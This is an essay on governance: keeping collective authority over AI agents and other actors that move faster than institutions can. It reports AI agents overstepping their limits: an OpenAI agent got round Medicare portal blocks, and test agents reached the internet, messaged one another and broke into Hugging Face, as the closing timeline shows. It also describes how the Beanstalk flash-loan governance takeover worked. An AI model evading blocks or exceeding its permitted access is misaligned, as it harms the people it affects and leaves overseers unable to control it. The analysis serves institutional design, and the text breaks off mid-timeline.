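# Keeping collective authority over AI systems that act faster than institutions can decide

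## What it means for AI to act faster than the bodies that govern it

Legislatures, regulators, company boards and members of associations take time to make binding decisions. Someone gives notice, people object, the body votes or rules, and officials carry out the result. AI systems can now take consequential actions in seconds, and the companies that build them release more capable ones every few months. A group may therefore find that an AI system, or the company running it, has already settled a matter the group had a right to decide. This concern is greatest with AI agents, which carry out a series of actions using tools such as a web browser.

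An Australian case from 2026 shows the mismatch on a small scale. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked some of the agent's requests. The agent got round the blocks and reached non-public files, as Information Age reported in *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Information Age's later timeline, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released to parliament. It puts the break-in at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time (18 June in California, the date some reports give).

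Services Australia, which runs the portal, and the minister responsible were supposed to decide who could see those files and whether the portal should stay online. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed the agency at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily inbox check. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline at six that evening, 88 days after the break-in. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

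Ministers called the impact relatively minor, and OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Of the 88 days, as many as 54 passed before OpenAI's security team had written up the incident, at least 29 more passed before the company told the government, and the agency accounted for only the last five or so. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the company's delay but also said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Most of the 88 days passed before the government knew of the breach, so deciding faster would not have helped it act before 10 September.

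### Collective authority, human control and safety

For those weeks, the agency lacked collective authority over one ageing portal. Collective authority is the power of a group, acting under agreed rules, to set, check and reverse decisions that bind its members. The group may be a nation acting through its parliament, or the members of a union or a standards body. In the Medicare case, public officials had set a rule (the blocks), but they could not check whether it held and could not reverse anything until someone told them.

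*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of human control. Technical control is whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and three of its authors work on tools for the kind of review it recommends, but the distinction does not depend on either fact. Many organisations lack such control. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) quotes one survey in which organisations reported 82% confidence in governing their AI agents but actively monitored only 47.1% of them. In another, 42% of organisations gave authority over AI to a single role, typically the chief information officer, who often had no power to halt a deployment. These figures are rough, because such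 surveys often come from firms that sell solutions to the problems they report.

Suppose an organisation fixed all these problems, and its founder had a working switch, good information and plenty of time. Human control would be complete, but collective authority would still be missing, because nobody else set the terms on which the founder uses the switch, and nobody else could overrule or replace the founder. Collective authority can coexist with one person's control of the switch. A parliament doesn't operate such controls itself, and Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person behind every consequential decision because committees blur responsibility. The arrangement is collective if that person holds the power under the group's rules and answers to the group for its use.

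Safety is not enough either, because a system may be reliable, obedient and free of accidents and still serve only its owner. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* describes an extreme case: human institutions by their nature spread power among many people, but someone could engineer an AI workforce to be loyal to a single master, which might make coups possible even in established democracies. Such a workforce could pass every test of whether it does what its operator intends.

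*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that if engineers could truly align AI systems to the public good, oversight of AI decisions would be less necessary and society would save its cost. But someone would still have to decide what the public good is when interests conflict, such as how much flood risk a town should accept to keep its housing cheap. The paper also holds that such trade-offs need a democratic legitimation that technical systems cannot supply, however capable they are. The two claims are consistent only if alignment reduces the need to supervise how a system carries out an aim but leaves the choice of aim to democratic institutions.

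### Three tempos

AI agents work in seconds. *Governing at Machine Speed* cites a figure of 27 seconds for lateral movement, the step in which an intruder passes from one machine on a network to others. The figure comes from CrowdStrike, a company that sells defences against intruders. Because the figure describes intrusions, it is a poor guide to how long an agent needs for ordinary office work, but it does give the order of magnitude for an action that people would want to interrupt.

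Developers release new models on a timescale of weeks to months, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the capabilities of the best systems as improving significantly from month to month. The most important models here are frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework defines the term similarly. The definition is meant to change as models improve, so a law about frontier AI covers different systems each year without any amendment, but someone has to keep determining which systems it covers.

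The Centre for Future Generations combines two estimates from 2023 and 2024 to gauge how fast AI is advancing. The computation developers use for training grows four- to fivefold a year, and algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Together, these multiply the effective input to training by 12 to 15 a year, so it doubles in a little over three months. The think tank calls this a gain in capability, but that goes too far, because a model trained with twelve times the input can't necessarily do twelve times as much.

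Institutions take months or years to act. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to pass, and the Centre for Future Generations expects legislators to find it difficult to amend. Australia moved faster. Albanese announced the Medicare breach in late September, and by 10 November an inquiry had made 18 recommendations, the government had accepted them all, and ministers had proposed a regulator with power to penalise AI companies. But the bill is not expected to reach parliament until early 2027, and Albanese gave no start date for the new duties, as Rhein-Zeitung reported in *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*.

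Institutions are slow partly because of how they inspect what they govern. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) describes industrial-era oversight as assuming a regulated entity that an inspector could examine periodically from outside. Algorithmic systems make overlapping decisions continuously. A daily check of a public inbox is periodic oversight, and it is probably adequate for most of what arrives there.

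### The speed of a running system and the speed of its development

Speed gaps measured in seconds cause different problems from those measured in months. When a running system acts within seconds, its action may be over before anyone can intervene. *Governing at Machine Speed* concludes that a person cannot notice, evaluate, escalate and act within 27 seconds, however well the process is tuned. This is right about intervention but leaves out authorisation, since the same people may have had weeks beforehand to decide what the agent could access. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that letting a system run when it acts faster than people can respond is itself the decision that gives control away, and that institutions should treat that decision as one they cannot undo.

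Once an AI agent has acted, there may be little left for institutions to decide. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may not always work on agents, since some of their actions are irreversible, and that several agents working together are even harder to oversee. The article also acknowledges that oversight costs money and reduces the autonomy that companies deploy agents for.

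AI development can outpace a rule even when no single action is too fast for anyone to follow, because the system changes while the rule stays the same. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example. Some current rules decide which models carry extra duties by the amount of computation used to train them. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model's results by using more computation when it answers. A model below the threshold may now do things that the drafters meant to regulate, without anyone having broken the rule.

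Checking can fall behind in the same way. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for when a developer trains or deploys a new generation before anyone has properly assessed what the previous one revealed. They point to OpenAI, where engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from agents under evaluation in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. This took about two months even though the engineers were inside the company and had full access. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not claim a general ratio from this one incident.

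These remedies cannot replace each other. The ability to halt a system within a second does not update a law written for last year's models. Slower development, which the heads of leading laboratories called for in September 2026, would give legislators more time, but it would not help an official dealing with an agent that is already acting.

### Regulatory lag and capture

Regulatory lag is the interval between a change in technology and the point at which binding rules take account of it. Scholars usually call it the pacing problem, as *The Moral Check* (2026) does, although "pacing" on its own now means deliberately slowing the rate at which companies develop frontier AI. The Medicare breach exposed this lag, because nearly five months later it was still unclear whether the break-in had violated any Australian law, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator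 after OpenAI's breach*. The proposed standards would fill part of the gap by requiring companies to disclose incidents rapidly and to allow independent evaluation of their models, iTnews reported in *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

A shorter lag is not always better, though, because legislators can write a rule before they know what it should require. The Centre for Future Generations, which criticizes slow legislation at length, also worries that the AI Act may have been premature and could lock European institutions into a course that the technology does not follow.

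Capture occurs when those who should be governed, or one faction, come to set the rules or control the body that sets them. It is a separate problem from slowness, since a captured regulator may act very quickly. Capture can come from outside pressure. According to the Centre for Future Generations, large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw services from whole regions as a negotiating tactic. Capture can also come from control over the supervisor's staffing. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a team inside a laboratory that is formally independent, although the laboratory decides who works on it and can end its contract. They propose asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. As a warning, they cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where the regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft and two crashes killed 346 people.

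Speed plausibly makes capture easier, because a governing body with no time to form its own view will rely on the company's. The Medicare case is not an example of this, but it suggests how it could happen. Services Australia learned of the break-in from OpenAI, whose agent had carried it out. Agency staff then went through the logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI's notice described. An agency with fewer analysts, or with an hour instead of a week, might have relied on the notice alone.

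### Deliberating or stalled

From outside, an institution that is deliberating can look the same for some time as one that has stalled. The Australian timeline contains some of both. OpenAI's email went unread for a day and a half, and nobody was deliberating during that time. On 15 September, executives discussed what taking the portal offline would mean before agreeing to do it. That discussion also delayed the shutdown, but it gave someone who knew the portal's users a chance to object.

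Hearing objections takes time, but it improves decisions and can make them easier to accept. The people who know what harm a decision will do are often not the people drafting it, and those who lose may accept a result more readily if someone heard them first. People also change their minds when they listen to one another. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) considers AI representatives that would carry structured models of the public's values and negotiate on its behalf in real time, without polling anyone. The paper acknowledges that agents which extrapolate from earlier preferences lack accountability, and that such schemes assume preferences stay fixed, even though discussion can change them. It proposes richer models of value as a possible remedy, but leaves open how these representatives could remain legitimate at speeds that rule out human oversight. For now, they could only predict what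 the public would have said, and the public could not vote them out.

Stalling has none of these benefits. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) calls one form of it governance theatre, in which committees multiply but decisions do not follow, though it also warns against overcorrecting towards speed without safeguards. Rosenbacke and colleagues blame the habit of trying to settle many details before taking any step. They would most like organisations to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge. This is a good but imperfect test, since a body might rightly reject every objection it hears. It should be paired with a deadline for the decision.

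Deliberation also loses much of its value if the matter is settled before a decision is reached. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the old practice of quarantine, in which ships waited outside the harbour because checking them took longer than sailing them in. The port could take its time because the ships were not yet unloading.

### The order of a designer's work

The designer is responsible for keeping a matter open for institutions to decide. The designer first checks whether an AI system would settle the matter by acting before they do, because some actions are easy to undo and need no new mechanisms. If it would, the designer then finds the response time, measured from the first sign of a problem to an effective stop, because a plan that relies on a person is useless if the action is over before that person hears of it.

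Those measurements show where a speed limit belongs, a standing rule that caps how fast a system may act or be developed, whether or not anything has gone wrong. They also show where people will be too slow under any cap, so the system needs a circuit breaker that automatically halts or slows it when a measure crosses a preset threshold. Because human attention is scarce, the designer then chooses which actions are worth holding until a person approves them. The next questions are who has the recognised power to stop the system and who may restart it, which need not be the same person or body.

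Once limits, monitors and switches are in place, the designer has to view them with some suspicion, because the people who run them may have gained the authority over AI that was meant to be collective. The last and hardest question is how these controls can work when a rival has agreed to none of them.

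## Establishing whether acting first really gives control

Before building anything to slow a fast actor down, a designer should check that speed is what gives the actor power. The case for thinking so has four premises:

1. Some actors act faster than their rivals and overseers.
2. Early acts create facts that are costly to reverse.
3. Some of those facts are the rules themselves, or control of the body that makes them.
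4. The group cannot answer before the facts have set.

If all four premises hold in the same case, whoever acts first can take over a decision that belonged to the group. Finding a different example to support each premise is much easier than finding one case where all four hold. Share traders act in millionths of a second but do not write the rules of the exchange. A government with a large majority can rewrite an electoral law, but this may take a year, and the opposition can see it happening.

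AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) sets out a more drastic argument, that speed threatens humanity's survival. AI may bring very rapid changes in technology and society. People need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response, so faster change leaves them with less control. AI Impacts compares this to a car's stopping distance, because even perfect brakes do nothing until the driver reacts. Events could eventually move so fast that people play almost no part in them, and a future that people do not steer is likely to be bad for them.

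That version doesn't require anyone to win, whereas the four premises describe someone gaining at a group's expense. Some of the objections that AI Impacts lists therefore don't apply to the four premises. It is reasonable to demand very strong evidence before predicting human extinction, and to object that the argument applies to many technologies without identifying the dangerous ones. But these objections are weak against the claim that a particular board or parliament lost a particular decision. Two others apply to both arguments, namely that AI may not accelerate events more than other technologies do, and that it will probably speed up the detection of problems too.

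### What a few microseconds are worth

Stock exchanges are a good place to measure the value of a small lead, because their computers record who arrived first. When a price changes in one market, offers at the old price stay open elsewhere for an instant, and traders race to take them before the people who made them can cancel. Economists call this latency arbitrage. All the traders may see the same public information at the same moment, but one still wins because the exchange processes orders one at a time, in order of arrival.

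Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so researchers could not see who had lost a race, or even that one had happened. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic for the shares of 350 large British companies. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, had used its legal powers to obtain the data, about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015. The economists counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the trade, at almost the same instant, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

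The shares of each top 100 company had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute, and races made up about 22% of trading volume. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms had 82% of the wins but also 87% of the losses, so the concentration reflects who takes part in races more than who wins them. In about 4% of races, the winning message arrived slightly after a losing one but was processed first because of small random delays inside the exchange's systems.

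The average race was worth about £2, and the British races added up to roughly £60 million a year. The economists extrapolate this to about $5 billion a year for share trading worldwide. That estimate is based on nine weeks of data from one country, and their range is $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. Aquilina and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022.

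This is strong evidence that some actors are faster than others and profit from it, but weak evidence that they gain control. The winners collect something like a small tax on other people's trading, but winning races doesn't let them change the exchange's rules. Their advantage depends on a rule made by others, that orders are processed strictly in order of arrival. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing these races, for example by collecting orders over short intervals and settling them together, would cut investors' cost of liquidity by 17%. They also point out that the firms profiting from the races have good reason to defend the present design. Those firms may succeed, but they would do so by lobbying, which takes months, so a lead of a few microseconds would not help them.

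Many studies of whether it pays to be first in consumer markets had a similar problem, because they relied on companies that were still in business and missed those that had failed. In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used historical records on about 500 brands in 50 product categories and found that almost half of the pioneers had failed. Companies that became early leaders did much better in the long run, and they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. So the first to act doesn't always keep what it gains. But people who live under a rule can't switch to another the way customers can usually switch to a later, better product, so control of the rules has to be studied separately.

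### A takeover in a single transaction

The clearest example comes from cryptocurrency. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that governs a blockchain project, usually by letting members vote in proportion to the tokens they hold. In many DAOs, software carries out the result without further approval. Beanstalk, one such DAO, issued a currency meant to stay at one dollar and gave votes to people who deposited certain assets with it. A proposal could contain code that would run if the proposal passed, so a majority could do almost anything, including moving the deposits.

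Beanstalk also had an emergency rule that let a proposal take effect at once if two thirds of the votes were in favour and at least 24 hours had passed since someone submitted it.

In April 2022 an attacker deposited enough of Beanstalk's currency to earn the right to make proposals, and submitted one whose code would transfer the organisation's assets to the attacker. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reported that the attacker had presented it as a donation to Ukraine. The developers said afterwards that they had found the proposal very strange but had not understood that an attack was in progress, and the 24 hours ran out.

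The attacker then took out a flash loan, which requires no collateral but must be repaid within the same blockchain transaction. If repayment fails, the network rejects the whole transaction. The lender therefore risks very little, and someone with little money can briefly control an enormous sum. *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, an analysis by the security company CertiK, reconstructs what happened next. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion, converted it into assets that carried votes, deposited them and voted for the proposal with more than 78% of the vote. The attacker immediately invoked the emergency rule, and the code emptied the deposits. After repaying the loan, the attacker kept about $76 million. A further $250,000 did go to a fund for Ukraine.

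Estimates of the damage differ because people counted different things. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the development team, Beanstalk Farms, gives about $77 million in users' non-Beanstalk assets. CertiK and *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 28 incidents involving DAOs, both put the total loss at $182 million. Blockworks describes a loss of about that size as a paper loss.

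This was literally capture, because one outsider held the power to set the rules and used it, though very briefly. The attacker never governed Beanstalk again, and according to Beanstalk Farms the team learned of the theft immediately, shut off voting and paused the system. Prompt detection did not save the deposits, because the vote, the theft and the repayment all happened in one transaction. In a case like this, faster detection and response do not restore the group's control unless something delays the action first.

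But members did have a full day to read the proposal, and a careful reader of the code might have seen what it did. The more serious fault was that Beanstalk's waiting period began when a proposal was submitted, at which point the attacker had hardly any votes. There was no wait between winning the vote and carrying out the result, so even a month's wait after submission would have left no time to respond to the borrowed majority.

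The theft also changed who runs Beanstalk, giving lasting power to a small group even though the attacker held a majority only for an instant. Beanstalk's later documentation describes a system in which members still vote, normally for seven days, but the small group jointly holds the keys and must carry out the result. Members can still pass emergency measures with a two-thirds majority after 24 hours, but these also depend on the keyholders to carry them out. Only the keyholders can pause or restart the system, and they can pause it without a vote if there is a dangerous flaw.

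### Whether a group can answer in time

MakerDAO, which also issues a dollar-linked currency, could delay approved changes but had set the delay to zero. In January 2020 its members voted down a proposal to raise it to 24 hours (The Block, 2020). Mariano Conti, MakerDAO's head of smart contracts, explained that the engineers had thought a software bug much more likely than a hostile vote, and a delay would also have held up the fix.

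Researchers contacted MakerDAO on 7 February to show that a takeover was feasible, and again on 18 February to explain how flash loans made it easier. MakerDAO announced a 24-hour delay on 21 February, according to *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020), the researchers' own paper. This two-week response was fast enough because nobody had attacked in the meantime.

By October the delay was down to 12 hours. That month, according to CoinDesk, a startup called BProtocol used a flash loan to obtain 13,000 of MakerDAO's voting tokens, worth about $7 million, and voted for a measure that its own product needed. MakerDAO thought the measure might have passed anyway, but treated the vote as a warning. Within days it put forward *Executive Vote* (2020), which passed and raised the delay to 72 hours so that members would have time to react to an attack.

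Unlike Beanstalk's, this delay comes after a proposal is approved but before it takes effect, so members can spot a hostile one and remove it in time. But the delay applies to defenders' changes too. The same vote also removed two emergency powers, one to freeze the prices that the system relied on and one to halt forced sales of collateral, because an attacker with borrowed votes could have used them. MakerDAO's *Maker DsChief 1.2 Governance Security Update Requires MKR Holder Actions* (2020) then proposed a more direct fix, which would keep voting tokens locked until the next block (the next batch of transactions added to the chain), longer than a flash loan can last. The proposal would also let members use the emergency powers instantly again.

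MakerDAO has never settled on a length for the delay. It had fallen to 16 hours by March 2024, when MakerDAO (2024) held a poll on raising it to 30, and it did reach 30. In February 2025 the organisation, by then called Sky, feared a hostile takeover, and its *Out-of-Schedule Executive Vote* (2025) proposed cutting the delay to 18 hours. A shorter delay would presumably let defenders' own changes take effect sooner. Most replies to the proposal asked for a fuller explanation, and the vote passed before anyone gave one, according to Protos' *Maker DAO drama flares amid proposal to tackle ‘governance attack’*. Two months later Sky's *STAR2 Allocation System Updates, Increase GSM Pause Delay* (2025) proposed raising the delay to 48 hours.

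That emergency vote also raised the limit on borrowing against voting tokens. Blockworks' *Emergency Sky proposal sparks governance debate* describes a critic who had often accused Sky of concentrating power among insiders, while the founder, Rune Christensen, said the changes fitted a wider effort to simplify governance. Whoever was right, members who wanted to know what they were approving got no answer in time. The people outrunning the group on this occasion were its own leaders, acting in the name of defending it. (Executives can gain on legislatures in the same way.)

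Slower attacks give a group a better chance to defend itself. In November 2023 someone spent ten hours buying votes in Indexed Finance, a DAO whose members had mostly lost interest but which still held some assets. The buyer proposed taking control of those assets. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, a founder called on members to vote against the proposal, and members narrowly defeated it. Six days later a second attacker bought more votes than the members could match.

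This time, the members had put forward their own proposal a day before the second attacker's. It would have locked the assets away permanently. Voting on it had begun before the attacker bought in, so the attacker's new votes did not count on it, and the members' proposal would have taken effect first. Nobody wanted it to pass. The attacker settled for about $10,000 and withdrew. Acting first did give control here, but to the slower side, because the rules fixed who could vote when voting began. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the members' escape to luck and unorthodox proposals, which seems fair. Afterwards Indexed Finance, like Beanstalk, handed control of its assets to a small group of keyholders.

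### Facts that a group can undo

Even a completed act may not be final. In 2016 a thief took about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain. Transactions on Ethereum were supposed to be irreversible, but most of the people running it adopted a changed version of the ledger that returned the money. This split the group, because some refused the change and kept the original version, which still exists as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

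An essay in Just Security gives a much larger example. Between 2020 and 2023, China forced its biggest technology companies to restructure, which wiped trillions of dollars off their value and, by the essay's account, broke Alibaba into six parts. According to the essay, Washington and Brussels probably wouldn't accept such losses. A state can therefore take back power that companies have held for years, but that ability is of little use if its legislature won't accept the losses involved.

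The same essay recalls the dilemma that David Collingridge described about half a century ago. A new technology is easy to control at first, but people then know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are plain, control has become slow and expensive. Collingridge preferred to keep decisions flexible and reversible rather than try to predict every harm. His dilemma supports the claim that what is established early is hard to undo, but it does not depend on anyone acting especially fast, because a technology that spreads over thirty years can become just as entrenched.

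### Company safety frameworks that became law

In September 2023 Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, promising stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks over the next eight months. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework of the kind these companies had already designed for themselves.

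California's legislature had time to respond, though. In the two years between Anthropic's policy and SB 53, legislators formed their own view and passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required outside audits and the ability to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after much of the industry had campaigned against it. A governor who supported SB 1047 would have changed the result, whereas slower companies probably would not have changed it much.

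This can reasonably be called useful drafting. The companies had learned which dangers they could test for and what a written plan might contain, which gave legislators a starting point. SB 53 then did what a voluntary framework could not: it made developers liable to fines for breaking their own published commitments, required them to report serious safety incidents to the state, and protected employees who raise concerns. A company that wanted to keep its freedom would not have chosen all of these rules.

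The case for calling it capture is strongest on the thresholds. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but it does not set the threshold itself, so the regulated companies still decide much of what the law requires of them. The legislature has delegated an important part of the rules, but it has not lost control of them, because it can change this by ordinary amendment. A case where the state had set a threshold over a company's objection would help show whether it could take that part back.

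Knowledge probably explains this outcome better than speed. In 2014 academic institutions released most machine-learning models. By 2022, according to Just Security, companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI index tracked. About 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry, up from around 20% two decades earlier. If most of a legislature's potential advisers work for AI companies, it would depend on those companies even if they released a new model only once a decade. The essay also suggests that the largest companies may ask for regulation partly because friendly rules would raise their competitors' costs. They could get that benefit by drafting the rules well, even if they worked slowly.

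### Bottlenecks and vetoes

Speed also loses much of its value when an actor must wait for something physical. An AI agent can copy a file in seconds, but a company that wants to train a much larger model needs chips, buildings and electricity, which can take years to arrange. Just Security notes that computing power appeals to regulators as something to control partly because they can inspect it. Even the share traders depend on microwave links, undersea cables and premises beside the exchange. Institutions have time to act while such infrastructure is being built. Beanstalk had no such time, because the attacker needed only software and an existing network.

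A slow body can also keep control if an actor needs its permission. Companies generally may not complete a large merger in the European Union until the European Commission clears it, so signing the contract quickly does not let them finish the merger before the Commission decides. Some DAOs similarly require a committee to vet proposals before members vote, according to Feichtinger and colleagues, who also suggest giving a small group a veto or limiting how much of the treasury one proposal may spend.

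Vetoes can fail when the actor finds a way round them, as happened with the Medicare portal's blocks. A body can safely be slow only if the actor really cannot proceed without its approval. A veto also gives power to whoever holds it, who may be quick, slow or mistaken. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 protected the companies from the legislature's attempt to regulate them.

### Separating speed from money, secrecy and scale

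The effects of speed and money are hardest to separate when one supplies the other. The attackers at Indexed Finance had to buy their votes and accept the risk that the price would fall before they could sell. Beanstalk's attacker avoided this by acting fast enough to borrow the money for only an instant, so the lender asked for no collateral. If voters had needed to hold their assets until the next block, the same attack would have required about $1 billion, or enough collateral to borrow it. In the Californian case, by contrast, the companies had money and expertise whether or not they moved quickly.

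A slow act can be as hard to respond to as a fast one if it is secret. In early 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun allegedly borrowed a large number of MakerDAO's voting tokens to sway a decision. Feichtinger and colleagues report that he returned them without voting after people noticed. Researchers have also designed schemes for buying votes that other members could not detect, though the survey found no known case of one in use. Someone could take months to buy a majority that way. The government also took weeks to respond to the Medicare breach because it did not know the breach had happened.

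Small acts can add up even when none of them matters alone. A single trading race worth £2 is trivial, but 537 a day in each of a hundred shares add up to a significant sum. Limiting the number of trades could reduce that total without slowing any of them. Similarly, when an AI company runs thousands of copies of an agent, limiting how many may act at once could help more than limiting how quickly each one acts.

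Even among DAOs, where software executes votes and speed should count for most, it is one cause among several. The 28 incidents in the survey were spread fairly evenly over four methods: paying for votes, getting hold of voting tokens, exploiting the way people use the voting system, and exploiting faulty code. Only some of these depend on acting before others can react. For any particular case, a designer can look for the cause with these questions:

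- **Would the outcome have been the same if the actor had waited a week?** If so, speed was probably not the cause. Beanstalk's attacker could not have kept the borrowed votes for a week, whereas the companies' frameworks would have served as a model for SB 53 just as well.
- **When did the group find out?** If it learned of the act long afterwards, it needed disclosure more than it needed a faster procedure.
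- **Could a slower actor with the same money, staff and information have done it?** If so, limits on speed will leave most of the actor's power in place.
- **Does a rule reward whoever arrives first?** The exchange's treatment of orders does, and changing such a rule may be easier than restraining everyone who responds to it.
- **Did the actor gain a say over the rules, or only a profit under them?** The London traders gained a profit. That can still be unfair, but it leaves the group able to respond in its own time.
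- **Did the group reach a decision that someone then blocked?** California's legislature did in 2024, so the place to look was the governor's office and the pressure on it.
- **What would it cost to undo the act, and would the group really pay?** A cheap reversal gives even a slow body real control. An expensive one may exist only on paper, and then the group has to act before the fact sets.

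## Measuring how long people have to intervene

People control an AI system only if their response time is shorter than the time a problem takes to cause irreversible harm. Both are measured from the first sign of the problem, and the response time ends with an effective stop.

Rosenbacke and colleagues connect this condition to cybernetics, the study of feedback in machines and organisms. If a controller's correction arrives too late, it keeps its formal authority but no longer affects anything.

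The test is easy to apply when the harm happens all at once. At Beanstalk, the developers had about 24 hours' warning from the strange proposal, but they needed longer. More often, harm builds gradually, with no single point of no return. The designer then has to ask how much permanent loss the group will accept and divide that by the loss per minute to find the time available.

### A worked example

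A hypothetical ministry uses AI agents that make 200 payments a minute, averaging $500 each, or $100,000 a minute in total. A fault sends all of the payments to the wrong people. Staff take 10 minutes to detect the fault, 30 to decide what to do and 5 to stop the agents. By then the agents have made 9,000 wrong payments, at a cost of $4.5 million.

Suppose parliament had told the ministry to risk no more than $1 million on any one fault. Staff would have 10 minutes to detect the fault, decide what to do and stop payments, but all 10 pass before anyone starts deciding. Cutting the time it takes to stop payments from 5 minutes to 1 would save $400,000, while cutting the decision from 30 minutes to 5 would save $2.5 million and might need only a rule telling the official on duty when to halt payments. With both changes the fault would still cost $1.6 million, so the ministry would also have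 to detect faults sooner, install an automatic halt or send payments more slowly.

The $4.5 million figure is right only if payments can't be recovered once they are sent. If the bank could recall any payment until midnight, a 45-minute response would be fast enough for a fault in the morning. Changing the payment terms may well be cheaper than getting officials to respond faster.

The example also assumes that every payment is wrong, which is the kind of fault people notice. If only 2% were wrong, the ministry would lose $2,000 a minute, but staff might not see the pattern for three days. Because the agents work day and night, the ministry would have lost about $8.6 million by then, almost twice as much as from the obvious fault.

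### Timing each part

Detection time runs from the first trace of the problem in any record to when someone responsible for the system learns of it. After an incident, investigators can calculate it from the logs. Before one, the ministry can plant harmless faults, such as payments to its own account, and measure how long staff take to notice. Timing should start at the trace, not the alert, because otherwise a monitor that raises the alarm late looks as good as one that raises it early.

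Decision time runs from then until someone with the power to stop the system gives the order. It includes finding out what is going on, reaching the right person and making the choice. It helps to time these separately, because half an hour spent weighing what a stop would do to pensioners may be worthwhile, unlike half an hour spent looking for a phone number.

The time to carry out the order ends with the system's last action, so the ministry should look for the last payment that left the bank, which may come well after someone pressed the button. The ministry also needs to know which agents are running, because an organisation can't promptly stop an agent that isn't on any list. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, though they call the figure rough because a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey.

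Averages are misleading for all of these. A team that responds in 10 minutes nine times and takes five hours the tenth time, on a public holiday, averages 39 minutes, but the ministry would lose $30 million on the holiday.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares, failed the test on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, described the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. According to the order, a technician had put new software on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to market. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That morning the old code began sending orders and kept sending them after it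 had filled the customers' orders.

While processing 212 small customer orders, Knight's system made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

Senior staff saw that something was wrong as soon as the market opened, because a large position was building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not block further orders. The monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy, raised no alarms, and did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. The account collected positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where a given position had come from.

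Knight's technology team then looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. This activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse. Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and the SEC concluded that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

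Most of the 45 minutes therefore seems to have been decision time, because the staff were trying to understand the fault before stopping it. Diagnosing first is sensible when a fault is cheap, but each minute of this one cost more than many firms earn in a year.

The first sign had come much earlier, at about 8:01 that morning, when an internal system sent staff the first of 97 automatic emails that named the order system and the disabled code. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The harm began when the market opened at 9:30, 89 minutes after the first email, and Knight stopped it about 134 minutes after that email. Stopping the system before the market opened would have cost very little.

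### When OpenAI recognised its agents' attack

OpenAI had weeks to intervene in a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking internal tests of hacking ability, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. The account of what Hugging Face knew on 16 July comes from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

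| Date in 2026 | What people saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had compromised an internal service, and took it offline |
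| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice |
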